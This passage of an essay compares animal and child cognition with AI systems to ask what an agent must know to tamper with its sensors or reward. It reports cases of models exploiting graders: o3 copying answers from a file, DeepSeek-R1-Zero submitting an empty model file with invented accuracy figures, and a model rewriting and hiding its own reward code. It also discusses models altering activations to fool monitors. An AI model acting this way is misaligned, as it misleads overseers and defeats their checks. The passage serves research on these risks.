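Chain length is the number of steps in the assigned task, but the exploit may be very short. In one run, o3 had to extract identification numbers from a large log, which takes about eight commands if done honestly. Instead, it used two commands to list the files in the folder, find one that already contained the answers, and copy them. When Thaman removed access to that file, o3 solved the task honestly. The shortcut required less planning than the task, so a high exploit rate in long chains could even mean that models are avoiding planning.

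In the cloth and string tasks, by contrast, pulling is the only way to get the toy or the food, so the number of actions required does measure something about the solution. But a longer string does not necessarily require a longer plan, because a crow guided by feedback can repeat the same two movements. The screen problem has only three stages but requires more foresight, because the crow must choose its first move while the later stages are out of sight. To measure planning in language models, a tester would have to vary the number of steps in the exploit and hide their results until the end.

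One of Thaman's examples comes closer to that. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the program that checked submissions and worked out that the program never opened the model file. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty file. The figures and the empty file were useless without each other, and the score came only after the run ended. Most models that showed their reasoning also gave reasons for their exploits.

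But DeepSeek-R1-Zero might have learned similar tricks during training. It shares its architecture and initial training with DeepSeek-V3 but had much more reinforcement learning afterward, and its exploit rate was 13.9 percent, compared with 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3. Like the crows that had practiced with sticks and stones, it may have combined familiar parts into a new plan, or it may have repeated a routine that had earned reward before. Testing it on a checking program with an unfamiliar kind of flaw would help distinguish these possibilities, especially if it couldn't try out its submission first.

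## Blindfolds and covered eyes: knowing how one's own perception works

Understanding one's own perception is the candidate prerequisite most specific to sensors. A baby can pull a cloth to get a toy without any idea that it sees the toy through its eyes, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero's trick with the empty file depended on knowing what the checking program could detect.

A cleaning robot could tamper with its camera without much of this understanding. If people had often held a photograph in front of the camera, the robot could predict from experience that the photograph would raise the reading. But it would have to learn separately what a cloth or a smear of paint does. A robot that knows it sees the room through a lens can work out that anything covering the lens will change the picture. An agent has to know that a channel exists before it can deliberately alter that channel by a method it has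 never seen used.

Babies and apes cannot tell us what they know about their own eyes. Many experiments therefore test whether they apply what they have learned about their own view to someone else's.

### Babies behind a cloth

Babies tend to look where an adult is looking. Brooks and Meltzoff (2002), in *The Importance of Eyes*, had an adult turn toward a toy with her eyes either open or closed. Infants of 12, 14 and 18 months all looked at the toy more when her eyes were open. The two older groups also looked at it less when the adult wore a blindfold than when she wore a headband, but the 12-month-olds acted as if she could see through the blindfold. This may be because babies have often closed their own eyes but have rarely had a cloth over them.

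Meltzoff and Brooks (2008), in *Self-Experience as a Mechanism for Learning About Others*, tested this explanation by giving babies the missing experience. They divided 96 12-month-olds into three groups. With the first group, an experimenter spent about seven minutes repeatedly raising a black cloth between the baby and various toys. She did the same with the second group, but the cloth had a window cut in it. The third group played with the cloth while it lay flat on the table. The experimenter then pulled a cloth over her own eyes and turned her head toward one of two toys, four times in all. Each time, a baby scored 1 for looking first at the same toy, −1 for looking first at the other, and 0 for looking at neither.

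A second experiment, with 72 18-month-olds, used a trick cloth that looked opaque on the table but was see-through when held close to the eyes. At this age babies normally don't follow a blindfolded adult, so the researchers were trying to teach them something that contradicted what they already knew. These were the average total scores:

| Age | Experience with the cloth | Score (−4 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
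| 12 months | It blocked their view | 0.12 |
| 12 months | They saw through its window | 0.69 |
| 12 months | It lay on the table | 0.56 |
| 18 months | It blocked their view | 0.12 |
| 18 months | It looked opaque but they could see through it | 1.04 |
| 18 months | It lay on the table | 0.33 |

The effects are modest, since a score of 1 means only one more correct look than wrong looks in four tries. But the experience made the younger babies follow the adult less and the older ones follow her more, so a general liking or dislike for the cloth would not explain both results. The lesson also depends on object permanence, because a baby who thought the cloth had made the toy vanish would have learned nothing about what an adult behind a cloth can see.

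During training, many of the 18-month-olds raised the opaque cloth in front of their own eyes, lowered it and reached for the toy. Babies with the trick cloth leaned toward and away from it, which made it more and less transparent. Babies in both groups were changing their own visual input and watching what happened. This could have begun as play, like pulling on a cloth or shaking a string, but a baby could learn from it that its view depends on what is in front of its eyes.

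In 2011 Atsushi Senju and colleagues used blindfolds to test whether 18-month-olds can predict how not seeing an event will affect what someone does. Eighteen babies played with opaque blindfolds, and another 18 played with see-through ones that looked the same. All of them then watched a video in which a puppet put a toy into the left one of two boxes. A woman sitting behind the boxes put on a blindfold, and the puppet took the toy away. After she took the blindfold off, and just before she reached out, 14 of the 18 babies who had played with opaque blindfolds looked first to the left, as if they expected her to search there. Only 6 of the 18 who had played with see-through blindfolds did so.

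The psychologist Cecilia Heyes suggested another explanation. Babies who knew they could see through the blindfold might have found it less distracting, and so been more likely to notice the toy leaving. The two groups would then have differed in what they had seen themselves, and their looks would be weak evidence of what they thought the woman had seen.

Predicting where she will search also takes several steps. *Evidence against implicit belief processing in a blindfold task* (2023) lists them: recognize the blindfold, remember one's own experience with it, apply that experience to the other person, work out what she can see, and infer what she believes. The study found no sign that a blindfolded person's beliefs automatically influenced adults' own responses, and suggests that the sequence may be too demanding to happen spontaneously. An agent needs only the first two steps to cover its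 own lens deliberately, so failing a blindfold test is poor evidence that it does not understand its own sensors.

### How much of this tampering requires

Meltzoff and Brooks consider three accounts of what the babies learned. The babies may have attributed their own experience of not seeing to the adult. They may have learned only that nobody can see through the cloth. Or they may have learned a relationship between a viewer, a barrier and an object, in which the viewer cannot see the object when the barrier is between them. Meltzoff and Brooks favor this last account, in which the relationship applies equally to oneself and to others.

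The difference matters to psychologists because only the first account clearly involves thinking about another mind. It matters much less for sensor tampering. A robot knows enough to block its camera if it knows that a barrier between the camera and the floor will keep the dirt out of the picture, even if it has no idea that anyone has experiences. *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* models the infants' behavior in roughly this way, representing the blindfold with an extra two-valued variable in a probabilistic network. A robot could use that variable without any concept of what it is like to see.

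### Apes and the goggles test

Heyes proposed the idea behind these experiments in 1998 as a test for apes. In its best-known form, a chimpanzee tries on two pairs of mirrored goggles that look the same except for the color of their rims. It can see through one pair but not the other. Two people then each put on a pair, and the chimpanzee can beg one of them for food. It has never watched anyone wear the goggles, so it cannot have learned how people behave in each pair and has to use its own experience of wearing them.

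Chimpanzees failed a version in which people wore buckets with visors. Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *The goggles experiment*, tried two others at a sanctuary in Uganda. In the first, 25 chimpanzees learned that a mask was either opaque or see-through, then watched an experimenter hold an identical-looking mask in front of her face and turn toward a toy. They looked at the correct side in about 60 percent of trials, whichever kind of mask they had learned about. Karg and colleagues suggest that following a gaze may be too quick and automatic to reveal whether chimpanzees reason from what they learned about the mask, because looking takes them almost no effort.

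In the second experiment, 18 chimpanzees could steal food from either of two boxes in front of a person who pulled it away if she saw a hand reaching in. One box had an opaque lid and the other a lid made of fly screen. The chimpanzees could see through the screen while the lid was open. Once it was closed, both lids looked opaque from their side, but the person could still see through the screen. The chimpanzees chose the opaque box 56 percent of the time. When the person left the room, they had no such preference.

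Over 24 trials, 56 percent is about 13 correct choices, compared with 12 expected by chance. The chimpanzees did no better when the second lid was ordinary transparent plastic, which should have been easier. During training, when they only had to notice which way the person was facing, they had reached at least 83 percent. Their choices didn't improve during the test, so they were probably not learning from the rewards. But such a small preference suggests the understanding is either weak or hard for chimpanzees to use.

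In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019), Kano, Krupenye and colleagues adapted Senju's test for 29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and 4 orangutans. Each ape first saw objects disappear behind an opaque barrier or remain visible behind a translucent one that looked identical from a distance. It then watched a video in which a person in an ape costume hid an object in one of two boxes while a man watched. The man then went behind the barrier. While he was there, the person in the costume moved the object to the other box and then took it away. The man came back and reached out between the boxes for six seconds.

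Where the apes looked first did not depend on the barrier they had experienced. The researchers also compared how long they looked at each box:

looking bias = (time on original box − time on other box) / (total time on both)

On this measure, apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque favored the box where the man had last seen the object, and the others had no clear preference. Only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during the reach, 13 that had experienced the barrier as opaque and 17 that had experienced it as translucent. If experience made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. That meets the usual standard for a single measure, but a common correction for testing two measures would lower the threshold to 2.5 in 100. Kano and colleagues had some reason to trust looking time more than first looks, because it has given more consistent results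 in similar studies. They also answered Heyes's objection by checking that both groups had paid equal attention to the object as it moved.

A skeptic can still argue that the apes learned only that the barrier blocks the line between eyes and object, and then applied a rule about how people behave when it is blocked. Kano and colleagues accept that their data don't rule this out. Even if the skeptic is right, what the apes learned would be enough for blocking a sensor, for the reason given above.

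Kano and colleagues cite studies in which ravens and scrub jays use their own experience of seeing or stealing hidden food to protect their stores from thieves. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024) reports that dogs don't use their experience with barriers to infer what others can see.

### Looking before choosing

In 2001 Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter published a more direct test of what apes and children know about their own seeing. An experimenter hid a reward in one of two or three tubes, sometimes in full view and sometimes behind a screen. The tubes pointed toward the subject, who could bend down and look inside before choosing. Three chimpanzees and three orangutans chose between two tubes, and 11 chimpanzees chose among three. The study also included 12 children with an average age of about two and a half.

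All the groups looked into the tubes more often when they had not seen the hiding, and looking helped. These are the results of trials with the screen:

| Subjects | Correct after looking | Correct without looking | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apes, two tubes | 83% | 45% | 50% |
| Chimpanzees, three tubes | 82% | 46% | 33% |
| Children, three tubes | 97% | 30% | 33% |

Call and Carpenter took this as a sign that the subjects knew when they lacked information and how to get it. But an ape might look for food out of habit, following the rule "reach for food if you know where it is; otherwise bend down and look around until you see some." It would then look more after the screen trials without representing its own ignorance, much as a hungry animal wanders until it finds something.

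Some details of the searches do not fit this rule. When apes found the first of two tubes empty, they took the other without looking inside in 27 percent of cases, so they stopped searching before they saw any food. With three tubes, however, chimpanzees who had found two empty took the third without looking only 14 percent of the time, and children only 5 percent. The chimpanzees also often kept looking after they had found the food. Looking took so little effort that an extra look is weak evidence either way.

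Comparing errors and unnecessary steps in this way, as well as success rates, is an example of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls signature testing.

*Do apes know that they could be wrong* (Call, 2010) tested the objection that apes look out of habit, using 26 gorillas, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Apes that had watched the reward being hidden usually chose correctly, so a search rule gave them no reason to look. They still checked the tube more often when the reward was better, like a traveler who knows the passport is in the bag but looks again before leaving for the airport. This suggests they treated their information as something that could be wrong. But a better reward might also make an ape more eager to look at it, so the result weakens the habit explanation without ruling it out.

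In other experiments, monkeys looked into tubes too, and apes and monkeys looked less when the tubes were transparent or when they could infer where the food was. Pigeons, rats and dogs do not readily look for missing information in this way.

An ape that bends down to look into a tube is controlling what it sees to get more accurate information. Tampering also exploits the way perception depends on the sensors, but its purpose is to make the information less accurate.

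### Children who cover their eyes

The best-known cases of people blocking their own sensory input come from Walter Mischel's studies of delayed reward at a Stanford University nursery school. A child could take a small treat at once or get a better one by waiting alone until an adult came back. In Mischel and Ebbe Ebbesen's 1970 experiment, children aged about three and a half to five and a half waited about one minute on average with both treats in view, and about 11 minutes with neither in view. Some covered their eyes with their hands or rested their heads on their arms. Others sang, talked to themselves or tried to fall asleep.

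A child can cover its eyes without knowing why this helps. If the sight of a marshmallow is hard to bear, putting a hand in the way brings relief, and the child may do it again. Harriet and Walter Mischel asked children to choose whether to wait with the treats covered or uncovered. Four-year-olds often preferred to keep the treats in view, which makes waiting harder. By about five or six, children chose to cover them and knew that this would help. Some children therefore use the strategy before most of them understand it, and learned tampering differs from deliberate tampering in the same way.

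Chimpanzees use a related strategy of distracting themselves. In 2007 Theodore Evans and Michael Beran let candies pile up in front of chimpanzees, who could keep them all but would get no more once they started eating. The chimpanzees held out longer when they had toys to play with. They also played with the toys more when the candies were within reach than when they were out of reach, so they were not playing only out of boredom. But they shifted their attention to something else without blocking their view of the candies.

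Neither case is tampering. The child can no longer see the marshmallow but does not conclude that the table is empty, and the experimenter gives the reward for actually waiting, regardless of what the child sees. Covering the eyes would be sensor tampering if a machine gave the child a second marshmallow as long as the child's eyes registered none on the table, and the designers meant this to reward putting the first one away.

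Chimpanzees also control what others can see. In *Chimpanzees strategically manipulate what others can see*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues found that chimpanzees left more food covered when they expected a competitor than when they expected someone who would share it with them. This is closer to tampering with an overseer's camera than anything the children did, because the chimpanzees benefited when a competitor didn't see the food. However, they only withheld information and did not create a false appearance.

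Whether blocking a sensor is enough depends on how the system treats a missing signal. If a cleaning robot earns reward whenever its camera detects no dirt, it can earn that reward by covering the lens with a cloth. If the camera has to show a clean floor, the robot could use a photograph of one, but it would have to know what a clean floor looks like to the camera. In software, deleting a log that contains an error blocks a signal, while writing a false log entry that records success fakes one.

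### A sponge that looks like a rock

The psychologist John Flavell drew a similar distinction in children's understanding of vision. At Level 1, a child knows whether another person can see something. At Level 2, the child also knows that the same thing can look different to that person. The blindfold studies test Level 1 knowledge, which is also the kind an agent needs to cover a lens with a cloth. Forging a reading requires something more like Level 2, as well as the idea that a thing can look like something it is not.

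In the 1980s, Flavell and colleagues tested whether young children could distinguish how an object looks from what it is. In one task, children saw a sponge painted to look like a rock and then squeezed it. The experimenter asked what it looked like to their eyes right now and what it really was. Four- and five-year-olds usually answered that it looked like a rock but was really a sponge. Three-year-olds tended to give the same answer to both questions, often saying that it looked like a sponge and really was one. With colors they usually made the opposite mistake, saying that a glass of milk behind a red filter looked red and really was red.

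The two errors would affect a would-be forger differently. A child who thinks a painted sponge still looks like a sponge to everyone would have no reason to use it as a fake, because they wouldn't expect it to fool anyone. A child who thinks the filter has turned the milk red could still use the filter to get a "red" reading from a color sensor, but would think of this as changing the milk and wouldn't foresee that someone looking from the other side would see that it is white. To maintain a false reading, an agent has to know which viewpoints show the false appearance and which reveal the truth.

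Three-year-olds may understand more than their answers suggest, since the two questions sound alike and use abstract words. In 2000 Francine Sapp, Kang Lee and Darwin Muir had them respond by handing over objects instead. An experimenter might ask for something to wipe up a spill, or for something that looked like a rock to put in a photograph. The children did much better at this than at answering the usual questions, so part of their difficulty is with language, and four is not a firm lower age limit for the ability.

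In 2009, Carla Krachun, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello tested chimpanzees without words by placing a large grape behind a lens that shrank it and a small grape behind one that magnified it, so that the smaller grape looked bigger. Some chimpanzees reliably chose the grape that was really larger, although individuals varied greatly. To check whether these chimpanzees had just learned to pick whatever looked smaller, the researchers gave them a task without lenses in which choosing the smaller amount earned the larger one. They all failed. Children aged four and a half passed an adapted version of the lens test, but four-year-olds did not.

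Correcting for a misleading lens is easier than predicting that it will mislead someone else. In *Differing views*, chimpanzees competed for food sticks of equal length, one of which looked longer from the competitor's side. At first the chimpanzees seemed to expect the competitor to take that stick, but it also looked more attractive to them, so they could have been projecting their own preference. When the researchers changed the setup so that the chimpanzees had no preference, the effect disappeared. Six-year-old children had predicted the competitor's mistake even though they could see that the sticks were equal. An agent would need to make the same kind of prediction to fake a reading for someone else.

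## Mirrors, robots and language models: having a model of oneself

To fake a reading for someone else, a robot has to know what that person can see, but it may not have to know much about itself. If it plans to warm a thermometer with a lamp, it can treat the thermometer like any other object. It has to move its arm, but it already does that when it moves a lamp for other reasons.

An agent whose goal is a thermometer reading therefore needs almost no model of itself to tamper deliberately. An agent whose goal is reward must also know which thermometer affects its own reward, and it may not be able to learn that from a description of the thermometers.

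### The shopper and the trail of sugar

The philosopher John Perry followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper who was making a mess. The sugar was leaking from a torn bag in his own cart. Anderson and Perlis, in *The roots of self-awareness*, point out that a better description of the culprit would not have helped him. If he had learned that the only bearded philosopher in the market was making the mess, he might have looked harder for a bearded philosopher. He stopped only when he realized that he himself was making it. Perry called the "I" in this realization an essential indexical. An indexical is a word like "I" or "here", whose reference depends on who says it and where. This one was essential because no belief without "I", or something that did the same job, would have made him check his own cart.

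The same gap can keep a robot from tampering. Suppose ten identical robots clean an office building. A panel in the basement has ten dials, and according to the manual, turning dial 4 makes Unit 4's camera show a spotless room, which raises that robot's reward from 7 to 10 a day. A robot that goes to the basement to turn one dial loses 1 unit of reward because it spends less time cleaning.

One of the robots, Unit 4, reads the manual but hasn't been told its own number. It knows how to raise Unit 4's reward, but it has no more reason to turn dial 4 than any other dial. If p is the probability that a dial is its own, turning that dial is worth 3p − 1 on the first day. With ten equally likely dials, this is −0.7, so the robot stays upstairs. Later, it sees its reflection in a polished elevator door, with a 4 on its chest. If it takes the reflection for another robot, nothing changes. If it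 recognizes itself, p for dial 4 rises to 1 and turning that dial is worth 2, although the robot has learned nothing new about dials, cameras or rewards.

The robot could also find its dial by experiment. If it turned the dials one by one, it would need 5.5 trips on average before its reward rose, and two days of extra reward would make up for those trips. It would know which dial to turn without learning that it was Unit 4. Reinforcement removes the need for that knowledge in much the same way. The gardener in the tomato garden never had to work out whose reward the bucket raised, because the reward went only to the program that had stepped into it.

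Anderson and Perlis argue that the word "I" is not essential. They imagine a robot called JP-B4 that leaks oil and is programmed to find any leaking robot, grab it and tow it to the repair shop. If the belief "I am leaking oil" enters its memory, it looks for something called "I" and probably reports that it can't find it. But suppose the program makes an exception and tells the robot to drive to the shop if the leaking robot's name is JP-B4. Now the belief "JP-B4 is leaking oil" sends it to the shop, so the name does for the robot what "I" did for Perry. An agent thus needs some internal label that links facts about itself to its own actions, and an animal or a robot without language could have one.

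The agent also has to attach the right facts to the label. A GPS receiver makes this easy, since it reports only the location of the robot that carries it. A camera shows other robots too, so JP-B4 would need a way to tell which robot in view is itself.

### Marks in the mirror

In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup published a test of whether animals can recognize themselves in a mirror. He gave four young chimpanzees a mirror for ten days. At first they treated the reflection as another chimpanzee, but after about three days they began using it to groom parts of their bodies they could not otherwise see. Gallup then anesthetized them and marked one eyebrow and the opposite ear of each with an odorless red dye that they could not feel. After waking, they hardly touched the marks until he brought the mirror back, and then they touched them repeatedly. Marked chimpanzees that had never seen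 a mirror before did not do this, and neither did several monkeys that had spent two weeks or more with one.

Beulah Amsterdam published a similar test for infants in 1972. She observed 88 children between 3 and 24 months old who had a spot of rouge on the nose. Babies between 6 and 12 months mostly treated the reflection as a playmate. Among those between 20 and 24 months, 65 percent recognized themselves.

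The most disputed results come from the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. In 2019 Masanori Kohda and colleagues injected a brown mark under the skin of the throat, where a wrasse can see it only in a mirror. Three of four fish scraped their throats after looking at their reflections. In 2022 the researchers reported that all 14 fish in a further test had done the same, bringing the total to 17 of 18. The fish did not scrape without a mirror, or when they saw another fish with the same mark.

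One objection is that the injection itself might itch. Kohda and colleagues found that a deeper injection made fish scrape without a mirror. Irritation can therefore cause the behavior, but it does not explain why fish with the usual injection needed the mirror. Another objection is that a brown spot looks like a parasite, which these fish are quick to notice. Blue and green marks produced no scraping. The fish may respond to parasites without any idea of themselves, or they may just not care about spots in those colors.

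Gallup took success in the mark test as evidence of self-awareness. Kohda and colleagues concluded that either some fish are self-aware or the test does not measure self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the animal has learned that the image moves exactly when it does, and uses the image to find things on its body, as a driver uses a mirror to see behind the car. In 1981 Robert Epstein, Robert Lanza and B. F. Skinner trained pigeons to peck at spots on their own bodies and, separately, to find spots using a mirror. The pigeons then pecked at a spot on their chests that they could see only in the mirror. Fish, pigeons and apes may also pass in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of wings, which do the same job in bats and insects but have different structures.

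Failing the mirror test is no easier to interpret than passing it. When Tanya Broesch and colleagues tested 82 Kenyan children aged one and a half to six, only two passed. Many stood still and stared at the mirror, possibly because they were unsure how to react to the mark. Dogs fail too, but they rely more on smell than on sight. *Do LLMs pass the mirror test?* (Pascal, 2026) describes an experiment in which Alexandra Horowitz let dogs sniff their own scent, either plain or mixed with aniseed oil. They showed little interest in the plain scent and investigated the altered one for longer. Pascal concludes that the dogs detected an anomaly by comparing the scent with an internal baseline, and argues that the mirror test measures the same ability. But the dogs may just have found the smell of aniseed interesting.

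The dispute over self-awareness matters less for tampering, because the robot at the elevator door only has to connect the 4 in the reflection with its own body. A rule about matching movements would be enough for that.

### A robot that worked out its own shape

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot with eight motorized joints that inferred its own body plan. It had information about its parts but not about how they fitted together. It started with a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then generated a set of simulated bodies that would have tilted in roughly the same way.

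The robot chose its next movement to tell these candidates apart. Suppose three simulated bodies predict that bending a front leg will tilt the robot by 10, 10 and 11 degrees, but that bending a back leg will tilt it by 2, 15 and 30. The robot would bend the back leg, because the result could rule out two of the three, while bending the front leg would reveal almost nothing. After several rounds, it tried out ways of walking in the most accurate simulation, then used the best one on the floor. When the researchers shortened one of its legs, it revised its model and found a new gait that moved it forward.

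The robot had a self-model in the sense that matters for planning, because it could predict what its body would do before moving. It did not represent itself as one robot among others or as something with thoughts. It did not face Perry's problem, because the simulation contained only one body and the program sent its commands to that body's real counterpart. A similar robot with a camera could use its simulation to find a posture in which one of its legs blocks the lens. If it also had an accurate model of what the camera would then show, and a goal which that image would serve, it could deliberately tamper with the camera.

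### Language models that predict their own answers

In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what language models know about themselves and their circumstances. Models' scores on it correlated moderately with their scores on a general knowledge test. The 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* therefore questions whether the dataset measures situational awareness specifically, and calls the wider evidence on the subject conflicted. A model that correctly states which company made it, for example, may be repeating something from its training text or prompt.

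In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for self-knowledge that a model could not have picked up in this way. They asked models about the answers they would give in hypothetical situations, such as what the second character would be, without letting them work it out in writing. Before any special training, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behavior and GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behavior. On new sets of questions, Llama predicted its own answers correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 percent of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4 percent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6 percent of the time.

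GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama's behavior leveled off at 35.2 percent, even with more training examples. Binder and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4o to behave differently, without giving it any information about the change. Its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and its old behavior 21.7 percent of the time. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that differences between two models could make each better at predicting itself without any introspection.

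Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. It would also make the result weak evidence of self-models, since a calculator can give the last digit of 17 × 23 by working out the product, without any model of itself.

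Results from 2026 conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers helped to predict their behavior better than other models' explanations did, even when the other models were stronger. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on the same facts about one of them, the other predicted that model as well as the model predicted itself.

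In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested behavior that matters more in practice, including giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and reward hacking. Their 12 entries included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They measured how often each model showed a given behavior under different conditions, then checked how well various predictions correlated with those rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

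| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| How other models actually behaved | 0.53 |

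A model's answers about itself were no more useful than its answers about AI agents in general. Larger models understood AI assistants better but showed no clear gain in knowledge of themselves. The only consistent effect of asking about "you" was that models understated harmful behavior.

The correlation with a model's actual reward hacking was 0.02 for its own predictions from a description, 0.29 for its predictions after seeing the exact questions, and 0.89 for the average behavior of the other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about a tenth of the reliable variation in reward hacking was specific to the individual model, so self-knowledge could add little. To plan a particular act of tampering, an agent has to predict what the act will do to the reading or the score, but it does not need to forecast its own habits.

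### Thoughts that researchers planted

A model might know its current internal state even if it predicts its behavior badly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a test of this that Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised in 2025. While a language model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the activations after a request to talk about dust and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

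A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the injected word, and then named it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best setting. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. The injections did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward "yes" does not explain the result. In one failed trial, where the injected word was "ocean", the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

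In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's answer, where it made no sense. The model later called this an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from before that point, the model accepted the word as its own choice. The model apparently used those earlier activations to judge what it had intended, so the injection in effect tampered with its record of its intentions.

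Other researchers have repeated the injection experiment on models with publicly available weights. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Gemma3-27B detected 10.8 percent of injections. After the researchers removed the internal direction that drives refusals, it detected 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. Training a model to deny having thoughts may therefore hide some of its ability to detect injections. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues raised a Qwen model's sensitivity to injections from 0.3 to 39.9 percent by prompting it with a document arguing that AI introspection was possible.

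It is less clear what the models detect. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that models often noticed an injection but made up its content, with "apple" as the most common wrong guess. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suspected that models notice only that something is odd. They added trials in which they changed nothing inside the model but used a prompt saying that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B often classified these as injections too. When it could also choose "manipulated prompt", it did little better than chance. This resembles Pascal's reading of the scented dogs, which may have noticed that something was wrong without knowing what.

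Singh and colleagues could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they do not conclude that models lack introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) presents evidence that some models process information about their internal states before reporting on them. In December 2026 Derek Shiller of Eleos AI reran the earlier experiments on a wide range of models. In *LLM Introspection* (2026), he calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection.

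Lindsey also found that models could partly control their activations. When Lindsey asked a model to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, the pattern for aquariums was stronger than when the model was told not to think about them. Offering a reward for thinking about a word had a similar effect. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of patterns in Claude that the model can report and adjust on request, unlike most of its processing. Some safety monitors observe a model's activations as a camera observes a room. A model that could adjust its activations at will might be able to change such a monitor's readings.

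### Body, internal states and scoring

*AI Deception* lists the ability to perceive "the world and itself" among the preconditions for deception. An account of tampering should specify what the agent has to know about itself, because "self-model" can mean knowledge of one's body or files, of one's internal states, or of how one is trained and scored.

An agent needs to know about its body when it has to use or alter that body in an unfamiliar way. A robot can cover its own lens on the first try only if it knows where the lens is and whether its arm can reach it, but it needs only ordinary control of the arm to warm a thermometer across the room. Similarly, a software agent has to know which files hold its program, logs and tests. It can edit them like any other files, so it may not need to represent them as its own.

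An agent does not need to know its own internal states to tamper with a camera, a log or a reward program, because none of these depends on whether the agent can describe its activations. Such knowledge could help against a monitor that reads activations, but an agent that knew which topics set off the monitor might avoid them without being able to observe its own state.

To tamper for the sake of its own reward, an agent has to know what determines the reward and that the reward is its own. The robot with the manual knew what determined the reward, but it didn't know the reward was its own until it recognized itself in the elevator door. Knowing whose reward it is becomes trivial when there is only one agent and one score. An agent that wants a certain reading as an end in itself doesn't need to know either of these things.

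*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides situational awareness into five levels, with knowledge of one's training and reward at the third and prediction of one's own behavior at the fifth. An agent could tamper with its reward without reaching the fifth level or knowing its whole training history. A software agent might find everything it needs in its working folder, such as a program that computes scores and a configuration file that names the current run. A test of what the agent knows before the task would miss this knowledge, because the agent would gain it during the task.

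## Language models that changed their own scoring

In *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model access to a version of its own code, including the part that computed its reward. The model occasionally rewrote that part. The paper describes this as the first known case of a model going from fairly harmless cheating to reward tampering without being trained to tamper.

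### A course in cheating

Before that test, the researchers trained the model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The first rewarded it for echoing the user's political views. In a later task, it could earn reward by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look finished. The researchers never trained it in the final setting, where it could edit its reward function, so it had never been rewarded for doing that.

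In 32,768 trials there, the model tampered with its reward 45 times. In seven of those, it also tried to hide the tampering by altering another file. Once, it made the function return a perfect score of 100 every time and did not tell the user. A comparison model trained only to be helpful made no attempt to tamper in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have tampered about 137 times, so chance does not explain the difference.

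The comparison model could presumably edit a file just as well, which suggests that the earlier tasks mainly changed what the model was inclined to do. They may also have given it practice. A model that has earned reward by editing a checklist might go on to edit any file that records how well it is doing, much as a robot that has learned to move a lamp toward one white box might move it toward another. Still, the model tampered in a setting where tampering had never been rewarded, and rewriting a program is quite different from ticking boxes. The model also hid its tampering, which is further evidence that it acted deliberately, because hiding it makes sense only if someone might look. A stronger test would have been to disconnect the reward function, tell the model so, and see whether it still made the edit.

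Denison and colleagues also tried to train the model out of tampering. When they taught it not to flatter users, it tampered much less often, though still more than the comparison model. Learning not to flatter users does not remove the ability to edit a file, so this training must have reduced the model's inclination to tamper. Adding standard harmlessness training made no significant difference.

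The experiment was artificial because the researchers had deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training, and given it a private scratchpad for making plans. Anthropic considers awareness of being in training necessary for a model even to consider reward tampering. Because the model had been told about its training, it did not have to work out that the code in front of it determined its own reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, which covers studies of models available up to mid-2025, rates the evidence for reward hacking as "weakly plausible", partly because nobody had confirmed that it emerges under natural conditions.

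### Stopped clocks and rewritten graders

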